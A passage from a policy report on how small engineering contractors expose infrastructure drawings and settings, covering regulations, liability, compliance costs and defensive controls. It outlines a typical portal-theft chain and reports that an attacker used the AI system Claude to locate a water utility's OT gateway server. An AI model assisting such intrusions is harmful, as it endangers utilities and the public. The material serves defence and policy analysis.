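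Falling payment rates weaken the claim that AI makes small contractors worth attacking. AI may cut a criminal's costs by more than the expected payment has fallen, but Anthropic judges that AI leaves "potential payoffs largely unchanged".

#### Whether small firms refuse too

None of these figures is specific to firms with a dozen staff. Coveware's and GuidePoint's clients have hired professionals who can tell them what paying a ransom would and wouldn't get them, and many of GuidePoint's have cyber insurance. A small contractor may face the same demand with nobody to ask except its IT provider. It could be more likely to pay because it panics, or less likely because it doesn't have the money.

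The median ransom payment in Coveware's data rose 167 percent in a quarter to $400,000, while the average fell 45 percent to about $1 million. Coveware thinks criminals are demanding more from mid-sized organisations as large ones become harder to extort. But the median was $325,000 at the end of 2025 and, given the 167 percent rise, must have been about $150,000 in the spring, so one quarter's rise may be little more than noise.

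Law firms are a closer comparison because they also keep clients' secrets. Coveware warns that several gangs are studying the profile pages of senior partners and phoning them to trick them into giving up data. In an open letter that it admits is an exercise in fear, uncertainty and doubt, Coveware forecasts that most of the 100 largest American law firms will suffer. Engineering firms' websites also tend to list their directors and those directors' projects.

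The same post explains why paying for silence is a poor bargain. Someone leaked the internal chats of Silent Ransom Group, a gang that extorts victims over stolen data alone, and the chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret. The specialist in the example should therefore assume that paying lowers its chance of losing the transmission company only to 40 percent, rather than to 10 percent.

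Coveware expects some gangs to respond by locking computers again, because a victim who can't work has a stronger reason to pay than one who fears embarrassment. A contractor with a substation due for testing on Monday would feel that pressure whatever its files contain, and good backups would again be its best protection.

### Selling what nobody pays to suppress

A thief whose victim refuses to pay can still sell the files. If AI leads to more thefts, more sellers will compete for what may be a small number of buyers, and prices should fall. Files are also easy to copy, so a buyer can't be sure of being the only one, and the files may be worth less each time someone sells them.

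AI could also increase demand. A buyer who couldn't make sense of 60,000 engineering files in 2020 may now be able to search them in a day, and someone who already has one utility's diagrams may pay more for the matching maintenance calendar. Both effects are inferred. Researchers would need the prices buyers paid for similar archives over several years to find out which is larger, but the forums where such sales happen are mostly closed.

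## Rules and contracts that bind contractors

Most laws on infrastructure security bind the owner. They affect a contractor only when the owner writes its duties into the contract, and a subcontractor only when the contractor does the same. A term that requires the contractor to pass these duties on is called a flow-down clause. American defence contracts have the strongest flow-down clauses.

### The North American grid standards

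NERC, the grid reliability body, writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become mandatory in the United States once the energy regulator FERC approves them. The standards bind companies that own or operate parts of the high-voltage grid. NERC's regional bodies audit those companies but have no authority over an engineering firm that only works for one.

CIP-011 requires a utility to identify and protect information that someone could use to break into or otherwise threaten the computers that run the grid. Network diagrams and lists of network addresses are typical examples. A file of relay settings may qualify, especially if it contains passwords. A laser scan of a power line almost certainly doesn't, and a single-line diagram usually doesn't either, because they describe the grid rather than its computers.

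CIP-004 controls who can see the protected information. The utility must authorise each person, including contractors' employees, and check at least every 15 months that they still need access. When someone leaves, the utility must withdraw their access by the end of the next day. Contractors' technicians who can log in to the control systems also need a background check and regular training.

CIP-013 requires a utility to have a plan for managing security risks when it buys equipment, software or services for its control systems. The plan must cover matters such as how suppliers report security incidents. But the actual contract terms, and whether the supplier keeps to them, are outside the standard's scope, so a utility can comply even if its supplier refuses a term or breaks one.

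These duties apply mainly to control systems that NERC's criteria rate as medium or high impact. For a substation in the 220,000-volt class, the rating depends largely on a points system. Each line counts for 700 points. To qualify, the substation needs more than 3,000 points, which takes five lines, and connections to at least three other substations. The new substation in the invented project has one line, so its systems would probably be low impact and the three standards would mostly not apply. Low-impact systems are subject to lighter rules, which since April 2026 have included controls on suppliers' remote access.

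The current version of CIP-013 took effect in October 2022, and the current versions of CIP-004 and CIP-011 took effect in January 2024. In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen the supply chain standards within 18 months, so utilities still work under the existing ones.

### The $2.7 million penalty

A utility can be fined for a contractor's mistake. In February 2018 NERC published a $2.7 million penalty against an unnamed utility, which the Wall Street Journal later identified as Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in California. A vendor had copied records from the utility's network to its own, against the utility's rules. Anyone on the internet could then access some of them without a password for 70 days. The exposed data covered more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and included network addresses and server names. A security researcher found and reported it.

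PG&E paid because it was responsible for protecting this kind of information and controlling who could see it. NERC can't fine a vendor that doesn't own or operate part of the grid. PG&E could try to recover the money from the vendor, but only under whatever contract they had signed.

The penalty gives utilities good reason to check what their vendors do with network data, but much less reason to worry about drawings. NERC would have had little basis for a penalty if the vendor had exposed laser scans or foundation plans in the same way.

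### Critical energy infrastructure information

FERC's rules on critical energy infrastructure information (CEII) cover drawings. They protect "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" that could help someone plan an attack, and exclude information that only gives a facility's general location. RAND draws a similar distinction between a map of a power line and the layout of a substation.

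FERC's rules on critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII) cover only documents that companies submit to FERC or that FERC creates. An outsider who wants a copy from FERC has to sign a non-disclosure agreement. If a utility gives its designer a drawing that FERC also holds, the rules don't apply to the designer's copy. The utility can mark the drawing as CEII and make the designer sign a separate agreement, but then the designer's duty comes from that contract, and only the utility has a reason to check that the designer complies. FERC's protection also expires after five years unless FERC renews it, and many drawings stay useful for much longer.

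### The American defence scheme

The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, applies its cybersecurity rules to subcontractors as well as the firms it hires directly. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US government's audit office, describes two kinds of protected data. Federal contract information is anything non-public that a firm receives or produces under a government contract, and a firm that holds it must meet 15 basic security requirements. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive, unclassified material that agencies must protect under a law or policy. Drawings of a substation on a naval base could well qualify. A defence contractor that holds CUI must meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

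The number of requirements depends on the data a firm handles, not its size, so a ten-person surveying firm with CUI must meet the same 110 as an aircraft manufacturer. It must also report security incidents to the department within 72 hours and pass both duties on to its subcontractors, according to *CMMC Updates* (2026) from NCMBC, a North Carolina centre that helps companies win military contracts.

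Who should check contractors' compliance is in dispute. Contractors used to vouch for themselves, but in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they weren't consistently doing what the rules required. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Firms at level 1 assess themselves every year. Level 2 covers CUI, and for most defence data it would require an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical data, and government assessors check the firms.

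Phase I of the CMMC programme, which relies mostly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase II would have made outside assessments a condition of winning many contracts from 10 November 2026, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July, so the requirement did not take effect in November. The department announced the suspension in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

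The 110 requirements, the self-assessments and the 72-hour reports still apply. The department suspended Phase II by memo without changing the underlying regulations, so it could presumably bring the outside assessments back quickly. Lawyers disagree about whether contracting officers can still ask for an outside assessment in the meantime. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) says they can, at the department's discretion, while NCMBC says they can't. NCMBC's reading fits better with the order to remove such requirements from tenders already under way.

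None of this protects the drawings of an ordinary private utility. GAO's definition of CUI excludes information that an outside organisation keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from an agency or was made for one. A proposed rule would extend CUI protection to every federal contract, including survey work for the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs hydroelectric dams. The rule was close to completion in October, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026), but it would still leave out private owners.

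### Europe and Britain

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, binds organisations in listed sectors such as energy, transport and water, generally if they have at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover. It requires them to protect their networks and information systems as a whole and doesn't single out engineering data. National authorities check compliance, and fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

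Engineering design and surveying aren't listed sectors, so NIS2 normally doesn't bind the firms that do this work, whatever their size. It affects them indirectly, through the owner, which must manage the risks from its "direct suppliers or service providers". The directive doesn't require the owner to assess subcontractors, because they are suppliers of a supplier. The 60-person maintenance firm in the invented project could be an exception. NIS2 lists companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and a firm of that size that maintains a utility's control network by remote login could count as one.

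EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law. Many were late, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. A contractor that works in several countries still has to look up each country's law.

In Britain, regulations from 2018 bind operators of essential services such as electricity and water. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would add companies that manage other organisations' IT and would let regulators designate individual suppliers as critical. Regulators could designate a small firm, but only if a failure of its systems could seriously disrupt an essential service. A firm with the only remote connection to a pumping station might qualify, but a surveyor wouldn't, because copying its scans would not interrupt the service.

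The Bill was still changing this autumn. Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that the government was considering new measures in August, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI-related incidents, which will need secondary legislation and consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. For now, small contractors should base their plans on the 2018 regulations and their own contracts.

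### A ten-person survey firm under each rule

Suppose an American utility wants to extend a 220,000-volt substation with six lines. It hires a design firm, which hires a ten-person survey firm to scan the yard and the control building. The design firm emails the survey firm a spreadsheet of the control equipment, including network addresses, so that the labels in the scan match the utility's records.

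The six lines count for 4,200 points. If they connect to at least three other substations, the control systems are medium impact and the spreadsheet falls under CIP-011. The utility must then authorise the surveyor's employees before they can access it, which it can't do if it doesn't know the designer forwarded the file. If an auditor finds out, the utility may have to pay a penalty, but NERC has no authority over the designer or the surveyor.

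The scan is probably more useful to a saboteur than the spreadsheet, because it shows the doors, the cable entries and the position of every cabinet. The CIP standards on information don't cover it, so the surveyor could leave it on an open server without violating them, although doing so might well breach the surveyor's contract.

The table shows what would happen if the same ten people did the same work for other owners.

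| Owner | Bound by the rules | Where the legal duty stops |
|---|---|---|
| Private US utility | The utility, for the spreadsheet only | At the utility |
| Private US utility, with drawings obtained from FERC | Whoever signed FERC's agreement | At the signatory |
| US naval base | Every firm that holds the protected data, including the surveyor | It doesn't, if each firm passes on the clause |
| EU utility | The utility, which must also assess the designer | At the designer, who has no legal duty but gets the utility's questions |
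| British utility | The utility | At the utility, unless a regulator designates a supplier under the new law |

The surveyor has a legal duty to protect the scan in only one of these five cases. In the other four, its duties depend on the subcontract the designer gave it, which may be the same standard form the designer would use for a car park.

### Stolen drawings and the duty to report

If a thief copies all of the surveyor's files, American law probably won't require the surveyor to tell the utility. Every US state has a breach notification law, but these mainly cover personal data, such as a name together with a social security number. A firm that stores such data for someone else usually has to tell the data's owner about a breach, but no equivalent duty applies to stolen drawings.

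A filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* shows the effect. Lighthouse Electric Company of Canonsburg, Pennsylvania, reported that hackers had been in its systems from 21 to 26 October 2024. The company discovered the breach on 23 December, 58 days after it ended, and wrote to those affected on 4 February 2025. It reported that the breach affected 7,128 people, six of them in Maine, and that it offered them 24 months of identity theft protection. The form has a field for the personal information the intruders took alongside people's names, but none for drawings, settings or clients' files.

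There is no evidence that the hackers took any engineering data from Lighthouse. But if they had, the company could have filled in the form correctly without mentioning it. Turner's notice about its 2026 breach covered only personal data for the same reason. The company wouldn't have had to file in Maine if the six Maine residents hadn't been on its records.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed by Congress in 2022, is meant to ensure that the US government learns of serious attacks on infrastructure. The organisations it covers would have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The cybersecurity agency CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the rule that would bring these requirements into force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in November that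 the final version had been under review at the White House since 1 October 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

Even then, CIRCIA may not close the gap. CISA's 2024 proposal exempts companies below the federal size limits for small businesses unless they meet sector-specific criteria, and a ten-person surveyor is far below those limits. The utility would probably be covered, but the proposal deals with incidents that affect an organisation's own systems and the information in them. Stealing the surveyor's copy from the surveyor's portal doesn't affect the utility's systems. Many commenters wanted the proposal to be narrower still.

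Defence contractors have a much stricter rule. A surveyor whose protected drawings of a naval base are stolen must report the theft within 72 hours, even if the thief took no personal data. Extending that duty to critical infrastructure would cost little, since a firm has to do nothing until it discovers a theft. It would also alert the infrastructure's owner to change its passwords and settings, which security requirements can't do. Small firms would still fail to report the thefts they never notice.

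### Flow-down clauses, liability and insurance

An owner can fill most of these gaps by contract. It can list the files it wants protected, require the designer to report any theft within a few days, and make the designer put the same terms into every subcontract.

A flow-down clause works only if the firm at the end of the contracting chain knows which files it covers. The Pentagon has a formal marking system, but contractors complained that it marks controlled information inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). A utility without such a system may declare every document confidential, and then a surveyor can't tell that drawings of the control building are more sensitive than drawings of the fence.

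Clauses can also remain in contracts after the rules behind them no longer apply. After the suspension of Phase II, Fuentes and colleagues advised lead contractors to consider whether the CMMC terms in their subcontracts were still enforceable or necessary. Until someone changes the subcontract, a small firm may still have to give its customer a certificate that the government no longer requires.

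Enforcement is harder further down the chain because the owner usually has no contract with the subcontractor. Suppose the theft from the surveyor, which only the surveyor could have prevented, costs the utility $540,000. The utility claims against the designer, whose contract limits its liability to its $200,000 fee. The designer then claims against the surveyor, which pays out all the $150,000 it has and closes down. The utility has lost $340,000 and the designer $50,000.

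Insurance can provide the money to back the surveyor's promise. If the surveyor had a policy that paid up to $1 million for claims by clients, the designer would recover its $200,000 and the surveyor would stay in business. But few small British firms have a separate cyber policy, and a policy that pays to restore computers may not pay for a client's new relay settings.

Insurers also attach conditions. *Think You're Too Small for a Cyberattack?* (2025), from the law firm Anderson Kill, advises construction companies to write down what their policy requires and follow it, so that the insurer can't refuse a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used MFA. Travelers said the company used it only on its firewall and not on the server that ransomware attackers got into. The company agreed to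 give up the policy. An owner that asks a contractor only for an insurance certificate could be relying on cover that the insurer cancels after an attack.

Small firms may also overestimate what the law requires, which could cost them a great deal of money. Anderson Kill writes that all federal contractors have had to comply with NIST SP 800-171 since 2016, but according to GAO, those with ordinary contract information need to meet only the 15 basic requirements.

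### What compliance costs a small firm

The best cost figures come from the American defence scheme. Fuentes and colleagues cite Pentagon estimates that an outside assessment costs about $105,000, and that meeting the NIST requirements in the first year costs a small business $148,200 and a larger one $543,400. The table applies these figures to two firms from the invented project, assuming both pay the same for the assessment.

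| | 12-person protection specialist | 900-person lead designer |
|---|---|---|
| Security work in the first year | $148,200 | $543,400 |
| Outside assessment | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Total | $253,200 | $648,400 |
| Per employee | $21,100 | $720 |

The small firm pays 29 times as much per employee, and its total cost is almost five times the average yearly profit of an American construction business. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small firms, puts the cost for some businesses at close to $600,000. GAO's figures for assessments alone range from $4,042 to $117,768, and the lowest are presumably for firms that assess themselves. Dropping the outside assessor therefore saves only a modest amount, because the security work costs more than the assessment.

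Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how much a theft would cost everyone, including the owner and the public. If a firm that spends nothing on security has a 10 percent chance of a theft each year, and full compliance would stop every theft, then compliance would prevent an average of 0.3 thefts over three years. At $253,200, the rule would break even if a theft did about $844,000 of damage in total, or more once yearly running costs are included. The theft of relay settings in use at several substations might do that much damage, but the theft of road drawings or most line surveys wouldn't.

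This is a good argument for tying strict rules to particular files and logins, as the defence scheme tries to do, instead of applying them to every contractor an owner hires. Covering the protection specialist but not the road designer costs the industry far less and gives up very little security.

### Paper compliance

A firm can also sign the form without doing the work. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys from August 2026, by the security companies Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which found that defence contractors were becoming more confident about compliance while their ability to prove it lagged behind. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) cites an earlier CyberSheath survey in which only 1 percent of contractors felt fully prepared for a Phase II audit. Both companies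 sell to firms that feel unprepared, but the inspector general, who has nothing to sell, published findings in 2019 that point the same way.

The US government's main legal tool against false certifications is the False Claims Act. A contractor that recklessly certifies something untrue can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who reports it can get a share of the money recovered. One contractor paid $4.6 million over inflated security scores, and another paid $875,000 over missing controls and false scores. Fuentes and colleagues argue that the suspension of Phase II increases the risk of liability, because executives now sign without an outside assessment to back them up. Their firm advises contractors on this problem, but the reasoning is sound. A private utility can't use the Act for its own losses and would have to sue for breach of contract.

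Outside assessors are the obvious remedy, but there are too few of them. Host (2026) reports in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that the Pentagon expected about 80,000 companies to need Phase II assessments, while only around 100 assessment organisations existed in May. If each company needs an assessment every three years, each organisation would have to complete about 267 a year, or more than five a week. Experts told Host that the Pentagon needs thousands. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for such a shortage.

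An outside assessment also shows only how secure a firm was when it was assessed. A firm can pass in March, give a new partner access to its portal in April and forget to remove it. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the scheme to rely less on point-in-time checks. This summer the department asked contractors which controls protect data best and whether self-assessments improve security in practice. The questions are sensible, but it is remarkable that the department still had to ask them after requiring the 110 controls for years.

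### Firms that leave the market

The Pentagon's main reason for suspending Phase II was that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. It cited reports from the Small Business Administration, which says the costs affect more than 100,000 small businesses, but neither the announcement nor the lawyers' summary gives the number that have left. Small firms make up about three quarters of the Pentagon's roughly 200,000 suppliers, so if even a small percentage left, that would be many companies.

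The responses from industry are weaker evidence than they seem. More than 1,100 came in, about one for every 70 companies that would have needed an outside assessment, and over half supported the suspension. Companies with the biggest complaints were probably the most likely to write. By contrast, MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most contractors in a survey by Redspin, which carries out assessments, had a level 2 certification or were still working towards one despite the pause. But firms that had already given up on defence work would be unlikely to answer such a survey.

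Losing small bidders weakens an infrastructure owner's security as well as raising its costs. Suppose four specialist firms handle the protection settings for a region's substations, and two of them stop because of a strict new rule. The remaining two take over the work and charge more, and each firm's archive now covers twice as many substations. The firms that left still have their old files but no longer have a client who can insist that they keep those files secure.

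## Technical defences and sharing fewer files

A small American defence contractor spends about $150,000 in the first year to meet the full list of security requirements. The controls that would stop a typical theft from a file-sharing portal cost much less, and researchers have measured how well some of them work.

This example uses an invented ten-person firm that designs power lines. Its portal holds 3,000 files, including survey scans, drawings and the layouts of four substations where its lines end. A thief follows the steps that Hudson Rock inferred for the Pickett theft, then returns to lock the firm's computers. The costs in the table are also invented and include staff time.

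| Step in the theft | Control | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| An infostealer copies the portal password from a designer's home computer | Managed devices: only company laptops can log in | $4,000 |
| The password sits in a criminal database for months | Checks for leaked passwords | $300 |
| The thief logs in | MFA | $1,000 |
| The thief copies the archive | Limits on bulk download | $500 |
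| Nobody notices | Logging and alerts | $3,000 |
| The thief locks the firm's computers | Offline backups | $800 |

All six controls cost $9,600. MFA accounts for about a tenth of that and has the best evidence behind it.

### Stopping the login

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of MFA on business accounts. Specialists at Microsoft reviewed a sample of suspicious accounts by hand, and the researchers scaled up the results to all of Microsoft's business accounts. They estimated that over five months in 2022, attackers got into about 1 percent of the accounts without MFA and 0.0079 percent of those with it, a reduction of 99.22 percent. Some of that difference may be because people who turn on MFA are more careful in other ways.

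Another test by Meyer and colleagues is closer to a portal theft, because the attackers already had the right password. It covered 7,861 accounts with MFA on which attackers had tried a leaked password, and MFA stopped 98.56 percent of the attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66 percent of cases, and an authenticator app failed in about 1 percent. All the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells MFA, but even a much smaller effect would justify spending $1,000.

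MFA appears much less effective in studies of whole organisations. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that link security controls to real incidents. In one of them, by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations with MFA were 1.44 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, the weakest result of eleven controls. The review suggests this may be because organisations apply MFA unevenly or because Marsh's clients face more skilled attackers.

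The line designer has ten employees, and perhaps 15 people at other companies also have accounts on its portal. If the firm turns on MFA only for its own staff, a thief can still log in with any of the outside users' passwords.

The type of MFA matters too. An attacker can use a fake login page to trick someone into typing in a code, then enter that code on the real site. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as a hardware key, works only with the genuine site. In Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), organisations with phishing-resistant MFA were 9 percent less likely to suffer a breach than those with ordinary MFA.

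Managed devices help at an earlier stage by keeping the work password off the family computer. The closest measured effect is for endpoint detection, software that watches computers for signs of an intrusion. Marsh McLennan found that each additional 25 percent of laptops and workstations covered was associated with a 10 percent lower chance of a breach. If those steps compound, full coverage would cut the risk by about a third compared with none. Firms that cover every laptop are probably better run in general, so the software itself may account for less of that reduction.

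The Zestix thefts are the best argument for leaked-password checks. Victims had neither changed the stolen passwords nor ended open sessions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MFA Failure Enables Infostealer Breach At 50 Enterprises*. A firm that gets an alert should do both, because an open session can let a thief in without a password. It should change the password on a clean computer, or the infostealer may copy the new one too.

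### Slowing the copying

A thief could copy 139 gigabytes, the size of the advertised Pickett archive, in about three hours over a 100-megabit connection. A limit of 5 gigabytes a day per account would stretch the copying to 28 days, giving someone who read the portal's logs every Friday several chances to notice. Without the limit, that person would discover the theft only after it was over, though the owner could still change its passwords and settings.

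A download limit measured in gigabytes, however, protects large scans but not the more sensitive relay settings and single-line diagrams, which might take up only 50 megabytes for a substation. It is better to limit the number of files. At 50 a day, the 892 Pickett files would take 18 days to download. The main drawback is that a designer who needs a whole project has to ask a colleague to lift the limit. A thief could also tell an AI agent to download 49 files a day, so the firm should set a much lower limit on its most sensitive folders.

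Nobody seems to have measured how many thefts download limits prevent. There is some evidence for logging, which Marsh McLennan ranks third among twelve controls, behind hardening and endpoint detection. But the same analysis found that organisations that rehearse their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsing can't stop a break-in, which suggests that such figures partly measure how careful an organisation is.

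### Backups, old software and invoices

An offline backup is a copy that the firm disconnects from its network so that an intruder can't erase it. The insurer Coalition (2026) reports that a record 86 percent of businesses refused to pay a ransom in 2025, and credits backups and response plans for this. The 2024 review found weaker support for the effect of backups. In one study, organisations with backups were no less likely to pay than those without, but those that could recover paid in 65 percent of incidents, compared with 84 percent for the rest. The line designer should therefore restore an old project from its backup every few months to check that the backup works.

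Backups don't help with stolen files. In 70 percent of Coalition's ransomware claims, attackers both locked computers and stole data. Attacks with data theft cost more than twice as much as those without it.

The two controls with the most consistent results in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* are reducing what attackers can reach from the internet and installing security updates quickly. In Marsh's data, organisations that hardened their systems, for instance by switching off services they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. In a separate study by Coalition, organisations running software its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times more likely to claim. These controls address weaknesses in two of the documented breaches, as Power Quality Engineering left a port open and Zaun's attackers came in through a Windows 7 computer.

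A ten-person firm can do much of this by owning less equipment. If it rents its email from a cloud company, it has no email server to update. One insurer in the review recorded claims from 0.19 percent of firms that ran Microsoft's email server, 0.14 percent of those that used Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07 percent of those that used Google's. The firms may differ in other ways, so these figures are a reason to rent email but not to choose one provider over the other.

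The firm should also protect itself against fake invoices, although they are unrelated to substation security. Email break-ins and payment fraud made up 58 percent of Coalition's claims, and the average loss from payment fraud was $141,000. Before paying into a new bank account, the firm can check the details for free by phoning the supplier on a number it already has.

### Deciding which files are sensitive

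An owner can't make sure that every contractor does all this, but it can limit what a thief could steal from them by deciding which files they receive.

ISO's *Organization and digitization of information about buildings and civil engineering works* (2020), better known as ISO 19650-5, is the international standard for securing sensitive project information, including the 3D models and attached data that project partners share in building information modelling (BIM). ISO's general security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, applies to a single organisation, so it doesn't suit a project shared by many firms.

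The process starts with a sensitivity assessment of the owner's infrastructure and any neighbouring sites. If nothing is sensitive, the owner only needs to protect commercial and personal information. Otherwise, the owner decides who is responsible, assesses the risks, chooses protective measures and records the risks it is willing to accept. It then writes security requirements for its contractors and a plan for handling a breach.

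Piazzi writes in *Understanding ISO 19650-5* that a common mistake is trying to secure everything, which becomes very onerous. The same kind of file can need different treatment at different sites. In Piazzi's example, the details of a camera system matter more at a museum full of valuable art than at a rural police station. Maintenance plans can also be sensitive, because they may show when the cameras are off.

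Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on protection against terrorism and hostile states, has turned the approach into questions for each stage of a project. Its *Building Information Model (BIM) Plain Language Questions* (2015) asks, for example, what the owner should leave out of files given to planning authorities, and whether sensitive systems should go into separate files. The handover questions cover returning, storing or destroying the data. The checklist still refers to an older British specification, but the questions remain useful.

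Engineers may not always recognise what is sensitive. NPSA's *Security in mind* points out that a building's steel structure can be sensitive, although few people think of it as a security feature, while some parts of a security system are harmless. It also advises owners to start early, because late changes cost more. In the invented transmission project, separating the relay settings takes an afternoon before the first drawing goes out, but weeks once they are in 400 files.

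### Giving each contractor only its part

The table shows how the transmission company could divide the files.

| Files | Line designer | Protection specialist | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route and terrain | All | None | All |
| Substation layout | Where the line connects | Control building | All, with protection equipment as plain blocks |
| Relay settings | None | All | None |
| Buried cables and live equipment | Wherever its staff work | Wherever its staff work | Wherever its staff work |
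| Outage dates | Its own | Its own | Its own |

The plain blocks let the builder check that a cable tray won't collide with a cabinet without showing which relay is inside. The divided calendar makes it harder to combine files, because a thief who steals the line designer's copy learns only when that firm will be on site.

Dividing files means someone has to prepare several versions of each model and update them all when the design changes. If the builder works from an outdated version, the mistake may cost more than a theft would. An owner with few sensitive files can manage this by hand, but one that marks half its archive as sensitive probably can't.

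The fourth row of the table has no exceptions because a digger driver who doesn't know about a live cable can die. Withholding too much information can also make the infrastructure less reliable. FERC and NERC want the people who test protection systems to review the design early, so the protection specialist needs complete protection drawings, even though they are among the most sensitive files in the project.

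Restrictions can also reduce competition. If the owner withholds drawings from bidders, the firm that did the last job still has them and can price the work more accurately, while a newcomer has to guess and add a margin. The owner could let every shortlisted bidder view, but not download, the same drawings under a confidentiality agreement. ISO intends the measures to be proportionate enough that small and medium-sized firms can still take part.

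### Keeping the files in an owner-run workspace

An owner can run a workspace where contractors open and edit files without keeping copies, instead of sending the files out. The owner can then require MFA for everyone, see who opened each file and cancel an account the day a job ends.

The workspace has to run the contractors' design software and handle large scans, or engineers will find ways to copy files out of it. Using these workspaces is also harder for small firms, because a ten-person firm with six clients might have to learn six systems, while a 900-person designer can assign someone to each.

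The more serious objection is that the owner keeps all the files in one place. If 40 contractors each hold the files for one project and each has a 2 percent chance of a theft in a given year, thieves will steal the files for an average of 0.8 projects a year.

| Where the files are | Average projects stolen per year | Most in one theft |
|---|---|---|
| With 40 contractors | 0.8 | 1 |
| In one workspace with a 0.5 percent chance of theft | 0.2 | 40 |
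| In both | 1.0 | 40 |

The workspace cuts the average loss by three quarters, but a single theft could expose all 40 projects and let the thief combine them. The owner can reduce that danger by separating the projects and ensuring that no everyday account can open them all. The worst arrangement is to build a workspace while contractors keep their own copies, because thieves can then steal files from either the workspace or the contractors.

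A workspace may be a mistake for a small town's water utility. If the utility protects its systems no better than its contractors do, moving the files there adds the risks of keeping them in one place without making theft less likely. The utility could rent a workspace from a specialist provider, though a provider with many customers is also an attractive target.

### Ending access and deleting old files

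If the chance of theft is 2 percent each year, a contractor that keeps files for thirteen years after a job has a 23 percent chance of having them stolen in that time. Deleting them at handover would remove that risk, but the contractor might lack the evidence it needs if someone sued.

The owner could resolve this by promising in the contract to keep a complete record and give the contractor access to it in a dispute. A contractor that doesn't trust the owner to keep that promise could move closed projects from the portal to an encrypted disk in a safe. This costs perhaps $100, keeps the evidence and prevents someone with a stolen password from reaching the files.

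An owner can't fully verify that a contractor has deleted the project files. It can ask for a signed statement and check that the project has gone from the contractor's portal, but it won't know about copies on a forgotten laptop. A promise to delete files also doesn't help after a leak because, as ISO notes, information is virtually impossible to recover once it is public.

Accounts are easier, because the owner can set an expiry date when creating each one. If the job runs late, the contractor will ask for more time. Without an expiry date, an account can stay open too long because nobody complains about it.

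### Separating contractors from OT

None of this protects an owner if a contractor's login leads straight to the owner's OT. The air-conditioning firm in the invented project needs only the work-order system, so its account should open nothing else. The maintenance firm needs to reach the relays, but its technicians can connect through a single monitored computer, with MFA, and only after the control room has switched on the connection for a scheduled job.

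Under that arrangement, phoning the control room adds a few minutes when something breaks at night, but it is still much quicker than a two-hour drive to the substation. The owner also needs an emergency procedure for when the phones or the MFA service are down, and should test it in advance.

The break-in at Monterrey's water utility shows why separate networks also need monitoring. Dragos found that within hours of gaining access to the office network, Claude had identified the server linking it to the operational technology (OT), a task that usually takes a person much longer. The attacker did not get past the password, but if they had, weekly checks for intruders would have come too late. Dragos still considers firewalls, separate networks and strong logins necessary.

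### Help for firms that can't protect themselves

Cyber Essentials is a basic British security certificate for organisations of any size. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control over user accounts and protection against malware. For the ordinary certificate, a firm assesses itself and an outside body checks its answers, while Cyber Essentials Plus requires an independent test of the firm's systems.

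Cyber Essentials-certified organisations made 92 percent fewer insurance claims last year, according to the UK government's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) explains that an earlier figure of 80 percent came from comparing certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy. But certified organisations worried more about attacks and thought they would probably have adopted the controls without the scheme, so the certificate itself may explain only part of the difference.

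A better test comes from the wealth manager St. James's Place, which asked more than 2,800 independent partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus certification. Security incidents fell by around 80 percent, according to the NCSC, Britain's national cybersecurity centre. The request resembles an infrastructure owner setting a condition for its small contractors. Because it came from St. James's Place, the result depends less on which firms would have volunteered. However, there was apparently no comparison group, and the NCSC helped develop the scheme. St. James's Place told IASME, the company that runs the scheme, that it chose certification over a single required product so that its partners could decide how to meet the standard.

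CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, estimates that only 7.38 percent of small British businesses and 1.44 percent of micro businesses hold a certificate.

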